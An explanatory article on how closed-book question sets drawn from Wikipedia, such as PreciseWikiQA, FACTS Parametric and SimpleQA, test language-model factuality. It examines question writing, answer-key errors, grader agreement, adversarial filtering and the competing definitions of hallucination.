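# Closed-book questions from Wikipedia as a test of language model factuality

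## Why a question tied to one Wikipedia page can be marked objectively

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes give fluent but false answers to factual questions. One simple way to measure how often this happens is to turn facts from Wikipedia pages into short questions, put them to the model without the pages or a search tool, and compare its answers with the pages. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests from Meta, does this in a part called PreciseWikiQA. One of its sample questions is "Who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951?"

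The answer to the question "Which president dismissed MacArthur from his commands during the Korean War?" is Harry Truman. A grader (a person or, quite often, another language model) can mark a reply by comparing it with that name, without knowing anything about the war.

An essay on why Truman dismissed MacArthur would be hard to mark objectively. It might get the date right but misquote a letter, exaggerate how far MacArthur wanted to widen the war, and take a side on whether the president acted wisely. Two graders would have to split the essay into claims, find a source for each, and decide how much a misquotation counts against a good account of the causes. They would also have to decide whether a judgement on which historians differ is a factual claim at all. Even careful graders could give different marks. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), which announced a set of 4,326 short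 questions that became an industry standard, explains that a long reply can contain dozens of factual claims, so limiting a test to short questions narrows its scope but makes factuality much easier to measure.

### Questions without the book

By the late 2010s, researchers had built large collections of factual questions to test whether a program could find an answer in a text. Natural Questions, from 2019, pairs queries that people typed into a search engine with Wikipedia articles that contain the answers. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) built an earlier collection, *TriviaQA*, by taking some 95,000 questions from 14 trivia and quiz-league websites and then gathering Wikipedia articles and other web pages as evidence. The program being tested either received the relevant text or had to search for it.

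Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, kept the questions but removed the documents. They called this "closed-book question answering", after the exam in which students must rely on memory. In the open-book equivalent, a system may search a collection of texts. The researchers further trained versions of T5, a Google language model, to answer from the question alone, so any correct answer had to come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. What a model can state from its parameters without outside help is its parametric knowledge.

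On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 25.9% for a model with 220 million parameters to 32.6% for one with 11 billion. Extra training on Wikipedia sentences, with names and dates blanked out for the model to restore, raised the best version to 35.2%. The best system that could look things up scored 41.5%. These scores are now of historical interest, but the method is still used. In current tests, such as PreciseWikiQA and FACTS Parametric, a finished model answers the questions without the extra training. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) presents FACTS Parametric, a set of 2,104 questions, as one of Google's four factuality tests.

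### What lets two graders agree

A question tied to one Wikipedia page can be marked objectively if the page really does answer it and if there is only one right answer, which fits in a few words and will still be right next year. A grader who has the page, or an answer key drawn from it, then only has to compare a short reply with a short piece of text. This requires the ability to read but no knowledge of the topic or opinion about it, so two graders should arrive at the same mark.

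Each assumption can fail, and older question sets supply the examples.

A page in TriviaQA can contain the answer to a question without supporting it. Because Joshi and colleagues collected the pages after the questions were written, they used a program to keep any page on which the answer appeared as a string of words. One question asks which 1961 commando film was inspired by the Dodecanese Campaign of the Second World War, and the answer is *The Guns of Navarone*. A page that only describes *The Guns of Navarone* as a 1961 war film would pass the filter, but a grader could not use it to confirm that the campaign inspired the film. In a test by Joshi and colleagues, a person who tried to answer from the pages succeeded for 79.6% of the questions with Wikipedia evidence and 75.3% of those with evidence from the wider web. PreciseWikiQA and FACTS Parametric avoid this problem by including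 a question only if the page supports its answer.

Writing a question with only one correct answer is harder than it looks. One question in Natural Questions is where the US launches space shuttles from, and the answer key has "florida". T5 answered with a launch pad at the Kennedy Space Center, which is in Florida, but the automatic marking counted this as an error. A sensible grader would accept it, but only by using geography that isn't in the key, and another grader may be stricter. Vague words cause a similar problem. TruthfulQA, an older set built around common human misconceptions, includes the question "What are some EU countries with big reserves of oil?" The answer in its key is that there are none. Models from Meta's Llama family tended to reply that the EU is not known for big reserves but that some members, including Denmark, do have oil. Bang and colleagues point out that "big"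 is subjective, so the mark depends on what the grader counts as big.

The MacArthur question has a small flaw of the same kind. In military usage, an officer who takes over a post relieves the person who held it, so the answer could be Matthew Ridgway, the general who succeeded MacArthur in the same month. Most readers will think of Truman, but "Ridgway" is a defensible answer, and a grader whose key listed only Truman would mark it wrong.

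PreciseWikiQA discards any question whose answer is longer than ten words, so each reply can be marked against a short key. A companion test in HalluLens has essay prompts such as "Describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion", and these need a different marking procedure that breaks each reply into separate claims. But even when the key is short, the reply may not be. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned selection of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's set, looked for replies that are hard for an automatic grader to mark. They had the grader mark each reply ten times, with the randomness of its output turned up, and then read the replies on which the ten marks differed most. One question was about who governed Assam for a few months in 1949. The model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he had stayed in office until May 1950. The test needs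 a rule about extra material like this, because the key doesn't determine whether the grader should mark only the name or the whole reply.

Numerical answers also need a rule for how close is close enough. A model was asked how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913, and it answered three a minute, or 180 an hour. The answer in the key was 200, and when the grader marked the response repeatedly, its marks again disagreed. Haas and colleagues responded by adding accepted ranges to the answer key. For the longitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the listed answer is 33.7738, and anything from 33.7586 to 33.8022 counts as correct. The range is somewhat arbitrary, but every grader applies the same one.

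If the answer to a question can change, the mark depends on when the response is marked. Natural Questions includes a question about who is the secretary of state for Northern Ireland. The answer key listed Karen Bradley, but T5 answered with her predecessor, James Brokenshire. Both names were correct at some point, and the question does not specify a date. Cheng and colleagues therefore accept only questions that specify a time, such as "Who was the US president in 1995?", or whose answers do not change. The MacArthur question qualifies because it specifies the month.

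Finally, the grader has to see the page or the key. Another PreciseWikiQA sample asks who played flute on "Living in the Material World". Few people could mark a reply from memory. A grader without the key would have to look up the answer, perhaps on a different page with different credits, or trust a name that sounds plausible. The risk is greater when the grader is a language model, because its own factual errors would affect the marks. The grader must also be able to recognise the answer in other words. Roberts and colleagues used a program that checked whether the reply matched the key exactly, ignoring capitals, articles and punctuation. It rejected "katherine kiernan maria mulgrew" as the name of an actress because the key had "kate mulgrew".

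These failures were common in the early collections. Roberts and colleagues read 150 replies that the scoring program had marked wrong on Natural Questions. Only 62% were real errors, and the rest were marked wrong because of faults in the test. Twenty replies gave the accepted answer in different words, another 20 gave a correct answer that the key lacked, and 17 belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the article behind them. Correcting for these faults raised the model's score from the mid-thirties to 57.8%.

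Stricter rules for choosing questions help a great deal. For SimpleQA, OpenAI required a single indisputable answer that would not change over time, and kept a question only if two people independently gave the same answer. A third person then answered a sample of 1,000 questions and agreed with the first two 94.4% of the time. About half of the disagreements came from mistakes by the third person or in the grading, and the other half from faults in the questions, such as ambiguity or websites that contradict each other. The third person had to find each answer on the web, which is harder than marking with an answer key, so graders have less to disagree about.

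### Agreement with a source is weaker than truth

Marking is objective here if different graders, working from the same named source, would give the same marks. Those marks can still be factually wrong. If a Wikipedia page has the wrong birth year for a painter, every competent grader working from that page will mark a model wrong for giving the correct year.

The gap matters more for obscure facts, where sources often conflict. While cleaning SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues had 1,218 questions left before comparing sources. They removed 101 because the question was clearly ambiguous or the sources pointed to different answers, and another 44 because the sources gave numbers more than 5% away from the accepted one. Together, these made up about 12% of a set that had already passed OpenAI's checks. Checking only one page per question would not reveal most of these conflicts. Tying each question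 to one page makes the marking consistent because it fixes the accepted source in advance, but it doesn't establish that the source is right. FACTS Parametric narrows the gap somewhat, since its annotators also checked each answer against the wider web and discarded facts when they found that sources disagreed.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that every test of this sort rests on three choices: a reference world, which fixes what counts as true; a view, which is the part of that world available to the model while it answers; and a conflict policy, which settles which source prevails when several disagree. Given these choices, each claim in a reply is true, false or unknown, and the reply contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

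In one example, a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a user asks where he lives. The model replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. The same reply is false when judged against the passage as the reference world, but true when judged against the real world.

For a closed-book question from Wikipedia, the reference world is the page as it stood on a certain date. The model answers without seeing the page, and if its answer conflicts with the page, the page is treated as correct. A grader only has to check whether the reply matches an entry in a fixed list of accepted answers. Liu and colleagues accept that no complete reference world exists for open questions about everything, and they recommend a bounded source with a version number, such as a Wikipedia snapshot. They call what such a test measures "referential consistency".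 The version number matters because Wikipedia changes daily, so two graders who open the same page a year apart may read different text.

### The other reason for choosing Wikipedia

Any stable reference work, such as a national biography or a chemistry handbook, would allow consistent marking. Wikipedia has a further advantage because developers are widely believed to include it in the training data of nearly every language model. Bang and colleagues assume this of most advanced models, and Cheng and colleagues made Wikipedia their mandatory source for the same reason.

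If a question came from a parish newsletter, a model could fail simply because the newsletter was never in its training data, so the failure would be weak evidence of how well the model retains what it was trained on. That explanation is much less likely for a question from a Wikipedia page, since Wikipedia is assumed to be in the training data. *NanoKnow* (2026), a study of small models with a public training corpus, found that they were consistently more accurate on closed-book questions whose answers the corpus contained. The assumption fits SimpleQA less well, because only about 80% of its questions come from Wikipedia by Bang and colleagues' count, and the rest draw on sites that a given model's training data may not include.

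A wrong answer alone does not show whether a model has learned a page that was in its training data.

### Factuality and hallucination

Bang and colleagues call PreciseWikiQA a test of hallucination, while Cheng and colleagues call FACTS Parametric a test of factuality, although the two tests look much alike. The labels differ because researchers disagree about what a hallucination is, and in particular about the role of the training data in defining it.

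For Bang and colleagues, factuality is agreement with an outside source that everyone takes as true, while hallucination concerns only what the model had access to. An extrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the training data. An intrinsic hallucination is output that is inconsistent with the text in the prompt. (Earlier work on summarisation used "extrinsic" for any statement that the source document could neither confirm nor refute, even a true one, so the word needs care.)

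In the example given for this scheme, a user asks in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers Tokyo in 2021, but the correct answer is Paris in 2024. The model has made a factual error, but under this scheme it has not hallucinated, because its answer matches its training data. If it had named Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, that would be an extrinsic hallucination. If the user instead supplies a document that places the 2024 Games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, answering "Paris" is an intrinsic hallucination, even though the Games were in Paris.

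The distinction is practical because the two problems have different remedies. Declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but adds nothing to its knowledge. Access to fresh documents lets a model correct Tokyo to Paris, which caution alone could not do. Bang and colleagues also argue that the truth about the world can be hard to define and at times controversial, whereas consistency with the training data refers only to material the model has been given. That standard is cleaner in principle, but hardly anyone outside the developer can inspect the training data, so their own test uses Wikipedia as a stand-in.

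*Innovation* (2026) describes an extreme version of this idea, a mathematical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. The framework defines a fact as a statement that can occur in the source of the training texts. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia, regardless of whether they are true.

Many researchers use "hallucination" more broadly, for any confident false statement. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe hallucinations as "plausible falsehoods". They asked an open-weight model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. OpenAI's announcement of SimpleQA also counts false outputs as hallucinations. By this definition, the Tokyo reply is also a hallucination.

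One reason to check answers against the world is that an error misleads the reader whether the model invented it or learned it, and the reader cannot tell which. There is also a historical reason. Liu and colleagues recount that the term "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation and summarisation, where there was always a source text to contradict. Once models began to answer from memory, there was no such text, so researchers checked answers against the world instead.

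Kalai and colleagues note that the broad and narrow meanings of hallucination coincide if the training data contain only true statements. A false statement cannot then have come from the data, so every factual error is also a departure from them. Real training data contain mistakes and go out of date, so the two meanings can differ. A well-made closed-book question avoids much of this problem. "When was the latest Summer Olympics?" would fail the stability rule of FACTS Parametric, because the answer depends on when the question is asked. If a question is about a fact that does not change, on a page that the model has very probably seen, a wrong answer will usually be a hallucination in both senses.

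The exception is an error that the model learned from another text. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, but PreciseWikiQA checks each answer against a key drawn from a single page. If a model repeats a common mistake from elsewhere on the web, the test therefore records a hallucination even though the mistake isn't one by their definition.

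## Choosing the pages and writing the questions

PreciseWikiQA starts with Wikipedia pages, and a language model writes questions about them. FACTS Parametric starts with questions people want answered and keeps those with an answer on a Wikipedia page. Most other differences between the two tests follow from this.

### PreciseWikiQA: from page to question

Bang and colleagues take their pages from GoodWiki, a collection of 44,754 English Wikipedia articles that editors had rated "good" or "featured" by September 2023. According to Wikipedia's good articles page, a good article is accurate, verifiable, neutral and stable, and covers its subject broadly. Such articles suit a test that takes its correct answers from the page, since a short article without references is more likely to contain mistakes.

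The pages differ greatly in how familiar their subjects are to a model. Many texts mention the Second World War or the band Maroon 5, but very few mention *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from Madagascar. While designing the test, Bang and colleagues noticed that the models' errors varied with how well known the topic was. If one random draw contained more obscure pages than another, the same model's score would change. They therefore use a measure called harmonic centrality to sort the pages by difficulty before drawing any.

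Harmonic centrality measures how easily readers can reach a page by following links. If d(y, x) is the smallest number of clicks from page y to page x, the harmonic centrality of x is the sum of 1/d(y, x) over all other pages y. Pages with no route to x add nothing. *How does it work?*, a help page for the ranking that supplies the scores, gives an example in which 50 pages link directly to a page, 80 more are two clicks away and another 100 are three clicks away. Together these pages add 50 + 80/2 + 100/3, or about 123, to the score, and pages further away add the rest. Boldi, Furia and Vigna (2025), in *Ten Years of Open Wikipedia Ranking*, explain that the ranking is published every year with the link data, so anyone can trace how a page got its score.

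Bang and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that a page's content probably appears often in training data. They divide GoodWiki into ten bins by score, from 0 (hardest) to 9 (easiest), and draw 500 pages at random from each. A program then splits each of the 5,000 pages into sections and picks one at random.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, writes the questions. It receives the page title, the chosen section and six rules. The question must be objective, concise, understandable without further information and answerable from the section alone. It must have only one answer, which must be a word or a phrase. In a separate step, the model receives the question and the section, and either answers the question or replies "unanswerable". If it replies "unanswerable", the program returns to the writing step. The program also discards any question whose answer is longer than ten words.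 Otherwise, the model's answer from this step becomes the answer key.

Splitting the work this way makes sense because a model that has misread a sentence could otherwise build the same mistake into both the question and the answer. A second reading might expose the mistake, though it could also repeat it. People checked only a sample of the finished answers. The code produces 5,000 new questions for each evaluation, so reviewing them all by hand would be impractical.

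### One section, three drafts

GoodWiki includes a page on the Instant Replay Game, an American football match in which the Green Bay Packers beat the Chicago Bears 14–13 on November 5, 1989. The Packers won in the last minute on a disputed touchdown pass from Don Majkowski to Sterling Sharpe. Suppose the random draw picks the opening section of this page.

A first draft of a question might be "Why was the Packers' winning touchdown controversial?" The answer has to explain that an official thought Majkowski had stepped too far forward before throwing, and that a video review reversed the call. That won't fit into ten words, so the program would discard the question. Graders could also disagree about how much of the explanation a reply must contain.

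Another draft might be "What was the score when the Packers beat the Bears in 1989?" The answer is short and on the page, but the Packers beat the Bears again that December by a different score. A model that gave the December score would be marked wrong for a correct answer, so the draft breaks the rule that a question must have only one answer. The answerability check would probably still pass it, because the model doing the check is given the section, which covers only one game.

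A version that works is "Who caught the Green Bay Packers' winning touchdown pass against the Chicago Bears on November 5, 1989?" The only correct answer is "Sterling Sharpe", because the date identifies the game and only one player caught the winning pass.

The December problem is general, because it is hard to judge whether a question makes sense without the page while the page is open. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Memory Alignment*, had this problem when they built FactualBench, a set of 181,176 Chinese questions. Some early drafts contained vague pronouns or ambiguous names that were clear only beside the source text. Others had several valid answers, a wrong answer in the key, or a subject too obscure to be useful. The researchers used GPT-4, an OpenAI model, to reread every draft without the source text and remove those with any of these faults. This check works well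 for a stray "he" or "the company", but it would catch the 1989 question only if GPT-4 happened to recall the second game.

### FACTS Parametric: from question to page

Cheng and colleagues began with questions that reflect the interests of many users. Some of the published questions still read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" and "who played harmonica on the rockford files theme song". Popular topics tend to produce easy questions, so the team picked the least frequent topics that enough people had still shown an interest in. Language models then filtered out questions that lacked a single, short and stable answer.

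Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, used a search tool to draft an answer to each remaining question. A question stayed in the set only if the search results included a Wikipedia page that supported the draft answer. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then tried to answer the questions from memory. Cheng and colleagues dropped any question for which at least one model's answer matched the draft, a method known as adversarial filtering.

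Three people then checked each question independently. They received the draft answer and a link to a Wikipedia page that might support it, but had to check the answer against the whole web. They marked an answer as inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support for it, or if sources disagreed. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact, and the question was dropped if they couldn't. If a simple correction could fix a question without changing what the user wanted to know, they made it, and another annotator decided whether to keep the corrected version. Someone who looked up the Packers' 1989 score on the web would have had a fair chance of finding both games.

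The final set has 2,104 questions. Cheng and colleagues published half of them and keep the other half private, and Kaggle, a Google-owned data science platform, runs the evaluations. Despite the extensive checking, the public half includes the query "cristian mijares record", with the answer 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws. Mijares is a boxer, and the question gives no date, so the answer will become wrong if he fights again.

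### Random pages or user interest

A random draw makes it clear what the score refers to. A result on PreciseWikiQA is an estimate for questions of a certain kind about GoodWiki pages, spread evenly over ten levels of difficulty. Anyone can repeat the draw, since the pages and the ranking are public. The drawback is that it produces many questions that hardly anybody would ask. One published sample is about where the film *Honeyland* ranked among the foreign films of 2019 in an IndieWire survey of critics. It's a good question for marking, but a model that gets it wrong has probably not misled anyone.

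A model's errors on FACTS Parametric are more likely to matter, because people have shown an interest in the questions. But the finished set is no longer a fair sample of what users ask, because Cheng and colleagues favoured rarer topics, required a Wikipedia page and removed every question that any of the five models could answer. A model that gets 40% of FACTS Parametric wrong may therefore be wrong far less often in daily use. Outsiders also cannot repeat the first step, because they lack the data on what users want to know.

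Zhang and colleagues built FactualBench from popular entries in Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia. They sampled millions of entries and dropped those with fewer than half a million views, which left 89,658. This threshold keeps out obscure subjects, but it also makes the test reflect readers' tastes. Film and entertainment account for 30% of the questions, more than any other field.

Whether obscure questions are useful depends on their purpose. Zhang and colleagues wanted material mainly for training models to use knowledge they already have, and obscure facts help little with that. A tenth of the PreciseWikiQA pages come from the most obscure bin by design. These pages are useful in a test of hallucination because a model must either guess or decline to answer when it reaches the limits of its knowledge.

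### Popularity bins or adversarial filtering

The ten bins set the difficulty of PreciseWikiQA before any model has answered a question. A later draw will have the same mix of famous and obscure pages, and researchers can report results for each bin. The models that Bang and colleagues tested gave more correct answers on well-connected pages, which suggests that centrality tracks difficulty. It is a rough guide, though, because centrality is measured for a whole page, while a question is about one fact. The page on the Second World War is very well connected, but a minor detail in it could be harder to recall than the rodent's home island. The help page *How does it work?* includes a warning that no centrality measure fully captures a notion as vague as "importance".

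Bins also can't keep a test hard. Once models know nearly everything in GoodWiki, they will do well in all ten bins and the test will no longer separate them. Cheng and colleagues used adversarial filtering to delay this. A question that every model answers correctly doesn't show which model is better, so removing such questions widens the gaps between strong models' scores.

But filtering also makes the absolute score hard to interpret. Suppose a new model, A, can answer 8,000 questions in a pool of 10,000. The five filtering models can answer 8,500 between them, including 7,500 of those that A can answer. Removing these 8,500 leaves 1,500 questions, of which A can answer 500. A's score falls from 80% to 33%, although the model itself has not changed.

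Another model, B, might also answer 8,000 questions in the pool but have much the same training data as one of the five filtering models. If the five can answer 7,900 of those 8,000, B gets only 100 of the remaining 1,500 questions right, or 7%. A and B were equal on the full pool, but A looks five times as good on the filtered set. Each of the filtering models would score zero if it repeated its earlier replies. The filtered set is hard for those five models in particular, and for other models to the extent that they resemble them.

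Cheng and colleagues chose open-weight models as the filter because their main comparison is between proprietary ones, such as GPT-5 and Claude, and this way no proprietary model on the leaderboard starts with an automatic zero. Some proprietary models may still have more in common with the filtering models than others do, and outsiders cannot estimate the effect because the paper does not name the five models used. The problem is easier to see in FACTS Search, a companion test in which models may use a search engine. Cheng and colleagues removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, then included that model in the ranking. When a search fails, the other models can sometimes answer from memory, which Gemini 2.5 Flash can rarely do on the remaining questions.

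Adversarial filtering also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 300 of the 10,000 draft answers are wrong. A filtering model that gives the true answer will not match the answer key, so nearly all of these 300 questions pass the filter. Their share rises from 3% of the pool to as much as 20% of the 1,500 questions that remain. The filter concentrates ambiguous questions in the same way. Human checking is therefore much more important after such a filter than after a random draw, and FACTS Parametric rightly puts it there.

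Bang and colleagues caution that HaluEval 2.0, an older benchmark that also keeps the questions models are most likely to get wrong, may make hallucination look more common than it is in ordinary use. This kind of selection also doesn't explain why the remaining questions are hard. Earlier research found that models learn facts about rare subjects less well, but Cheng and colleagues leave it to later work to check whether rarity explains the difficulty of FACTS Parametric.

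### Fresh or fixed questions

PreciseWikiQA uses new questions for each evaluation so that they cannot have appeared in any model's training data. One set could therefore be easier than the next. Bang and colleagues ran each of their 13 models three times to measure the variation. The standard deviation across runs averaged 0.56 percentage points for the share of correct answers and 1.01 points for the hallucination rate, defined here as the share of attempted questions that a model answered wrongly.

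These numbers are small, and about what chance alone would produce. A model that can answer a quarter of all such questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points across random sets of 5,000. Writing new questions for each set therefore seems to add little to the variation from random sampling. But if two models are each tested once, on different sets, a one-point gap between their shares of correct answers could easily be due to chance.

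A fixed set gives every model the same questions, and each question only has to be checked once, so it is worth paying people to do it. However, published questions may end up in training data. Keeping half of FACTS Parametric private limits the damage, but outside researchers then can't inspect that half for mistakes like the boxing record.

A fresh set of questions depends on the model that writes it. Another task in HalluLens has models invent names of businesses, events and products, then tests whether models treat them as real. The results changed with the model that invented the names. Mistral Nemo, from the French company Mistral, treated names as real least often when it had invented them itself, but still did so 75% of the time. Bang and colleagues responded by alternating between three models to invent the names. PreciseWikiQA uses a single model to write its questions, and that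 model is also one of the 13 tested. Any bias is probably smaller there, because a Wikipedia passage leaves the writer less freedom than a request for made-up names. In the instructions for their code, Bang and colleagues recommend using the same question writer and grader to replicate their results.

They also allow developers to swap GoodWiki for a version of Wikipedia that better matches a model's training data. This helps a developer track one model over time, but two laboratories that use different versions are not running quite the same test.

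Publishing a new fixed edition every so often is a compromise between the two designs. *FactQA*, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, does this with questions from randomly chosen Wikipedia pages on 24 topics. Models tested on the same edition get the same questions, and an edition that has leaked can be retired. A program selects each edition's questions by several criteria at once, including how difficult they are for a group of test models and how little they resemble questions in existing benchmarks. Difficulty in FactQA therefore depends partly on the choice of test models, as it does under adversarial filtering.

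### Questions from a database

Many facts are already stored in tables, and a program can turn them into questions without using a language model to interpret prose. *ERBench* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) does this with five public databases on films, football players, airports, music and books.

Their method relies on functional dependency, which means that the values in some columns of a table determine the value in another. In the film database, the year, the director and one of the stars together determine the title. The program fills in a template to ask whether there is a 2009 film starring CCH Pounder and directed by James Cameron. A correct reply says yes and gives the title, *Avatar*, in its explanation. The program can check both parts by matching text, allowing for some differences in spelling.

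Links between tables make longer questions possible. The director column in the film table points to a separate table of directors, which lists their years of birth. The program can join the two tables to ask whether the director of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* was born in the 1950s. To answer, a model has to recall that Chris Columbus directed the film and that he was born in 1958. Each further join adds another step. When someone updates the database, the questions and answers change too.

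Checking the explanation is important because a model can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question. Cheng and colleagues exclude such questions for that reason. Oh and colleagues found that Llama 2, an early Meta model, got 5% of the film questions right when the correct answer was yes, and all of them right when negative wording made the correct answer no. It was evidently answering "no" to almost everything. Oh and colleagues also use multiple-choice questions, which a model can also guess, though less easily.

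The dependencies can fail too. John Cazale appeared in two films that Francis Ford Coppola directed in 1974, *The Conversation* and *The Godfather Part II*, so year, star and director do not always determine one title. Oh and colleagues leave the database's owner to make sure that the dependencies hold. A larger limitation is that a database holds only the kinds of facts it has columns for. Film databases list directors and running times, but a question like the one about *Honeyland* and the critics' survey has to come from prose.

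### What the pages leave out

GoodWiki contains well under 1% of English Wikipedia, which has 7.6 million articles according to Wikimedia Enterprise. An article gets its rating when volunteers care enough to bring it up to standard, so the collection partly reflects what they enjoy writing about. It includes a page on New York State Route 268, a former highway in Erie County, but omits far more important subjects whose articles are mediocre. FACTS Parametric can draw on the whole encyclopedia, but it loses questions on subjects that people often ask about and Wikipedia doesn't cover, because the annotators can't find a page for them.

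This matters because models answer questions about encyclopedia facts more accurately than questions about other things, as Mosolova and Seddah (2026) found in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*. They gave 30 open-weight models multiple-choice questions from quizzes that people had written for other people. The models were strong on history, geography and mathematics, and much weaker on celebrities, music, films and the news. All 30 gave the correct diameter of the golden sphere at Auroville, an experimental township in India. Only four correctly chose what was on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, got from a merchant, fewer than the seven or eight expected from random guessing among four options.

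Mosolova and Seddah suggest that encyclopedic sources may cover such details less systematically, though they did not measure what Wikipedia contains. Wikipedia does cover popular culture, as the questions about Kevin Abstract and *The Rockford Files* show. Mosolova and Seddah's result is better evidence that a model's score on encyclopedic facts is a poor guide to its everyday knowledge. They also tested a small group of people, who did gradually worse as the questions on a topic got harder. On topics where a model was weak, however, it did about as badly on the beginners' questions as on the expert ones. A test designer who judges difficulty by what people find hard could therefore badly misjudge how hard a question is for a model.

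PreciseWikiQA also uses only English pages, so its scores may not hold for other languages. When Mosolova and Seddah put the same 3,300 questions to the models in six languages, average accuracy was 51% in English and French but between 45% and 47% in Italian, German, Spanish and Dutch. Some models could therefore recall a fact in one language and not in another, and an English score would overstate the accuracy a Dutch user can expect.

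A different encyclopedia can also favour different models. On the questions that Zhang and colleagues drew from Baidu Baike, GPT-4 answered 66% correctly, behind the Chinese models Qwen2-72B with 74% and DeepSeek-V2 with 76%. All three models are now old, and without a matching English test the comparison can't separate knowledge of Chinese subjects from skill in Chinese. A model could be weak in either, and questions from English Wikipedia wouldn't show it.

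## Checking the answer key and the grader

A correct reply can be marked wrong because the answer key contains a mistake or because the grader misapplies the key. A false reply can also be marked correct, for example because it matches a mistake in the key. In a well-made test, these faults affect a few percent of marks. They hardly mattered when models got half the questions wrong, but they matter a great deal once a model's own error rate falls to a few percent.

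### Faults in the key

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the full paper on SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) describe faults that remained in the questions after their own checks. Some questions were ambiguous because they asked for the distance between two cities without specifying whether to drive or fly. Another, about when the Pacific National Exhibition displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, was clearly worded but had two correct answers, because the fair displayed the car in both 2014 and 2015. If the key lists only one of those years, a model that gives the other gets no credit.

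Questions from ordinary users are very often ambiguous. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) found that over half of the questions in NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without the accompanying articles, were ambiguous. Often it was unclear which event or person a question referred to. The paper's dataset lists the plausible answers to 14,042 of the questions, with a reworded question to fit each answer.

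A key can also have the wrong level of detail. *Towards Robust Evaluation* (2024), a survey of question-answering datasets, takes an example from Min and colleagues' collection: "Where is the telephone area code 571 located?" The answer could be a list of cities, a list of counties or northern Virginia. The reworded version asks for cities. Haas and colleagues found the same problem with dates in SimpleQA, where some questions asked for a month and year, or for a full date, but the key gave a more or less precise date.

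The FACTS Parametric question about the boxer Cristian Mijares's record is undated, although his record can change. A model whose training data predate his latest win would answer 58 wins instead of 59, and the grader would mark this outdated answer as false. Cheng and colleagues also require each question to target a single fact, but a boxing record consists of three numbers. They mislabel the answer type as "Person".

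The question about the boiling point of triphosgene, a chemical reagent, is better because the answer is a single number that doesn't change and the question specifies degrees Celsius. The key lists 206 °C and accepts answers from 203 to 206. The range extends only below the listed answer, so 203 passes and 207 fails, although 207 is closer. The range probably covers the different values printed in reference works. If so, it allows for disagreement between sources rather than for rounding.

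### When Wikipedia contradicts itself

François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman, received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) found that a Wikipedia table of the dukes dated the title's creation to 1492, the year of his birth. If a question asked when the title was created, a reply of 1515 would be marked wrong if the answer key came from that table, but right if the key came from a Wikipedia page with the correct date.

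To find out how common such conflicts are, Semnani and colleagues drew 700 single facts at random from English Wikipedia and used a language model with a search tool to look for passages elsewhere in the encyclopedia that contradicted them. The model flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample (99% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.0%). The 3.3% is a lower bound, since the search can miss contradictions. The same method found conflicts for 4.0% of the AmbigQA examples, even though Min and colleagues had designed that dataset so that each reworded question has a unique answer.

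When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but not necessarily the one in the key. If each is equally likely to be the false one, contradictions would make a key drawn from random Wikipedia facts wrong about 1.6% of the time. Mistakes that no other page contradicts would add to that. The reviewed articles in GoodWiki may well be better than average, but Wikipedia's mistakes are typically in the kinds of facts that closed-book tests ask about. In Semnani and colleagues' larger collection of 331 contradictions, 55% were numerical, and 23% were differences of a single unit, often in a date or year. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and another 15% are numbers.

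Bang and colleagues had people check 250 of the automatically generated answers in PreciseWikiQA, and 243 (97.2%) were correct. Two more were partly correct, and the annotators presumably could not verify the other five. (The paper puts the unverifiable answers at "0.02%", but a share of 0.02, or 2%, would make the numbers add up to 250.) With a sample of this size, the true share of correct answers could plausibly be between 94% and 99%.

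The annotators judged each answer only against the Wikipedia text used to write the question. They could therefore tell whether the question-writing model had misread the page, but not whether the page itself was wrong. For example, they would have had to accept 1492 based on the Châtellerault table.

Sources disagree most visibly about obscure facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects such cases in ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 closed-book questions to which web sources give two or more incompatible answers. Biographies give Frederick Douglass's birth year as either 1817 or 1818. Mother Teresa's birthday is listed as both 26 and 27 August 1910, because she was baptised on the 27th and regarded that as her "true birthday". News reports of a New Zealand vote on same-sex marriage give the number of members in favour as either 78 or 80.

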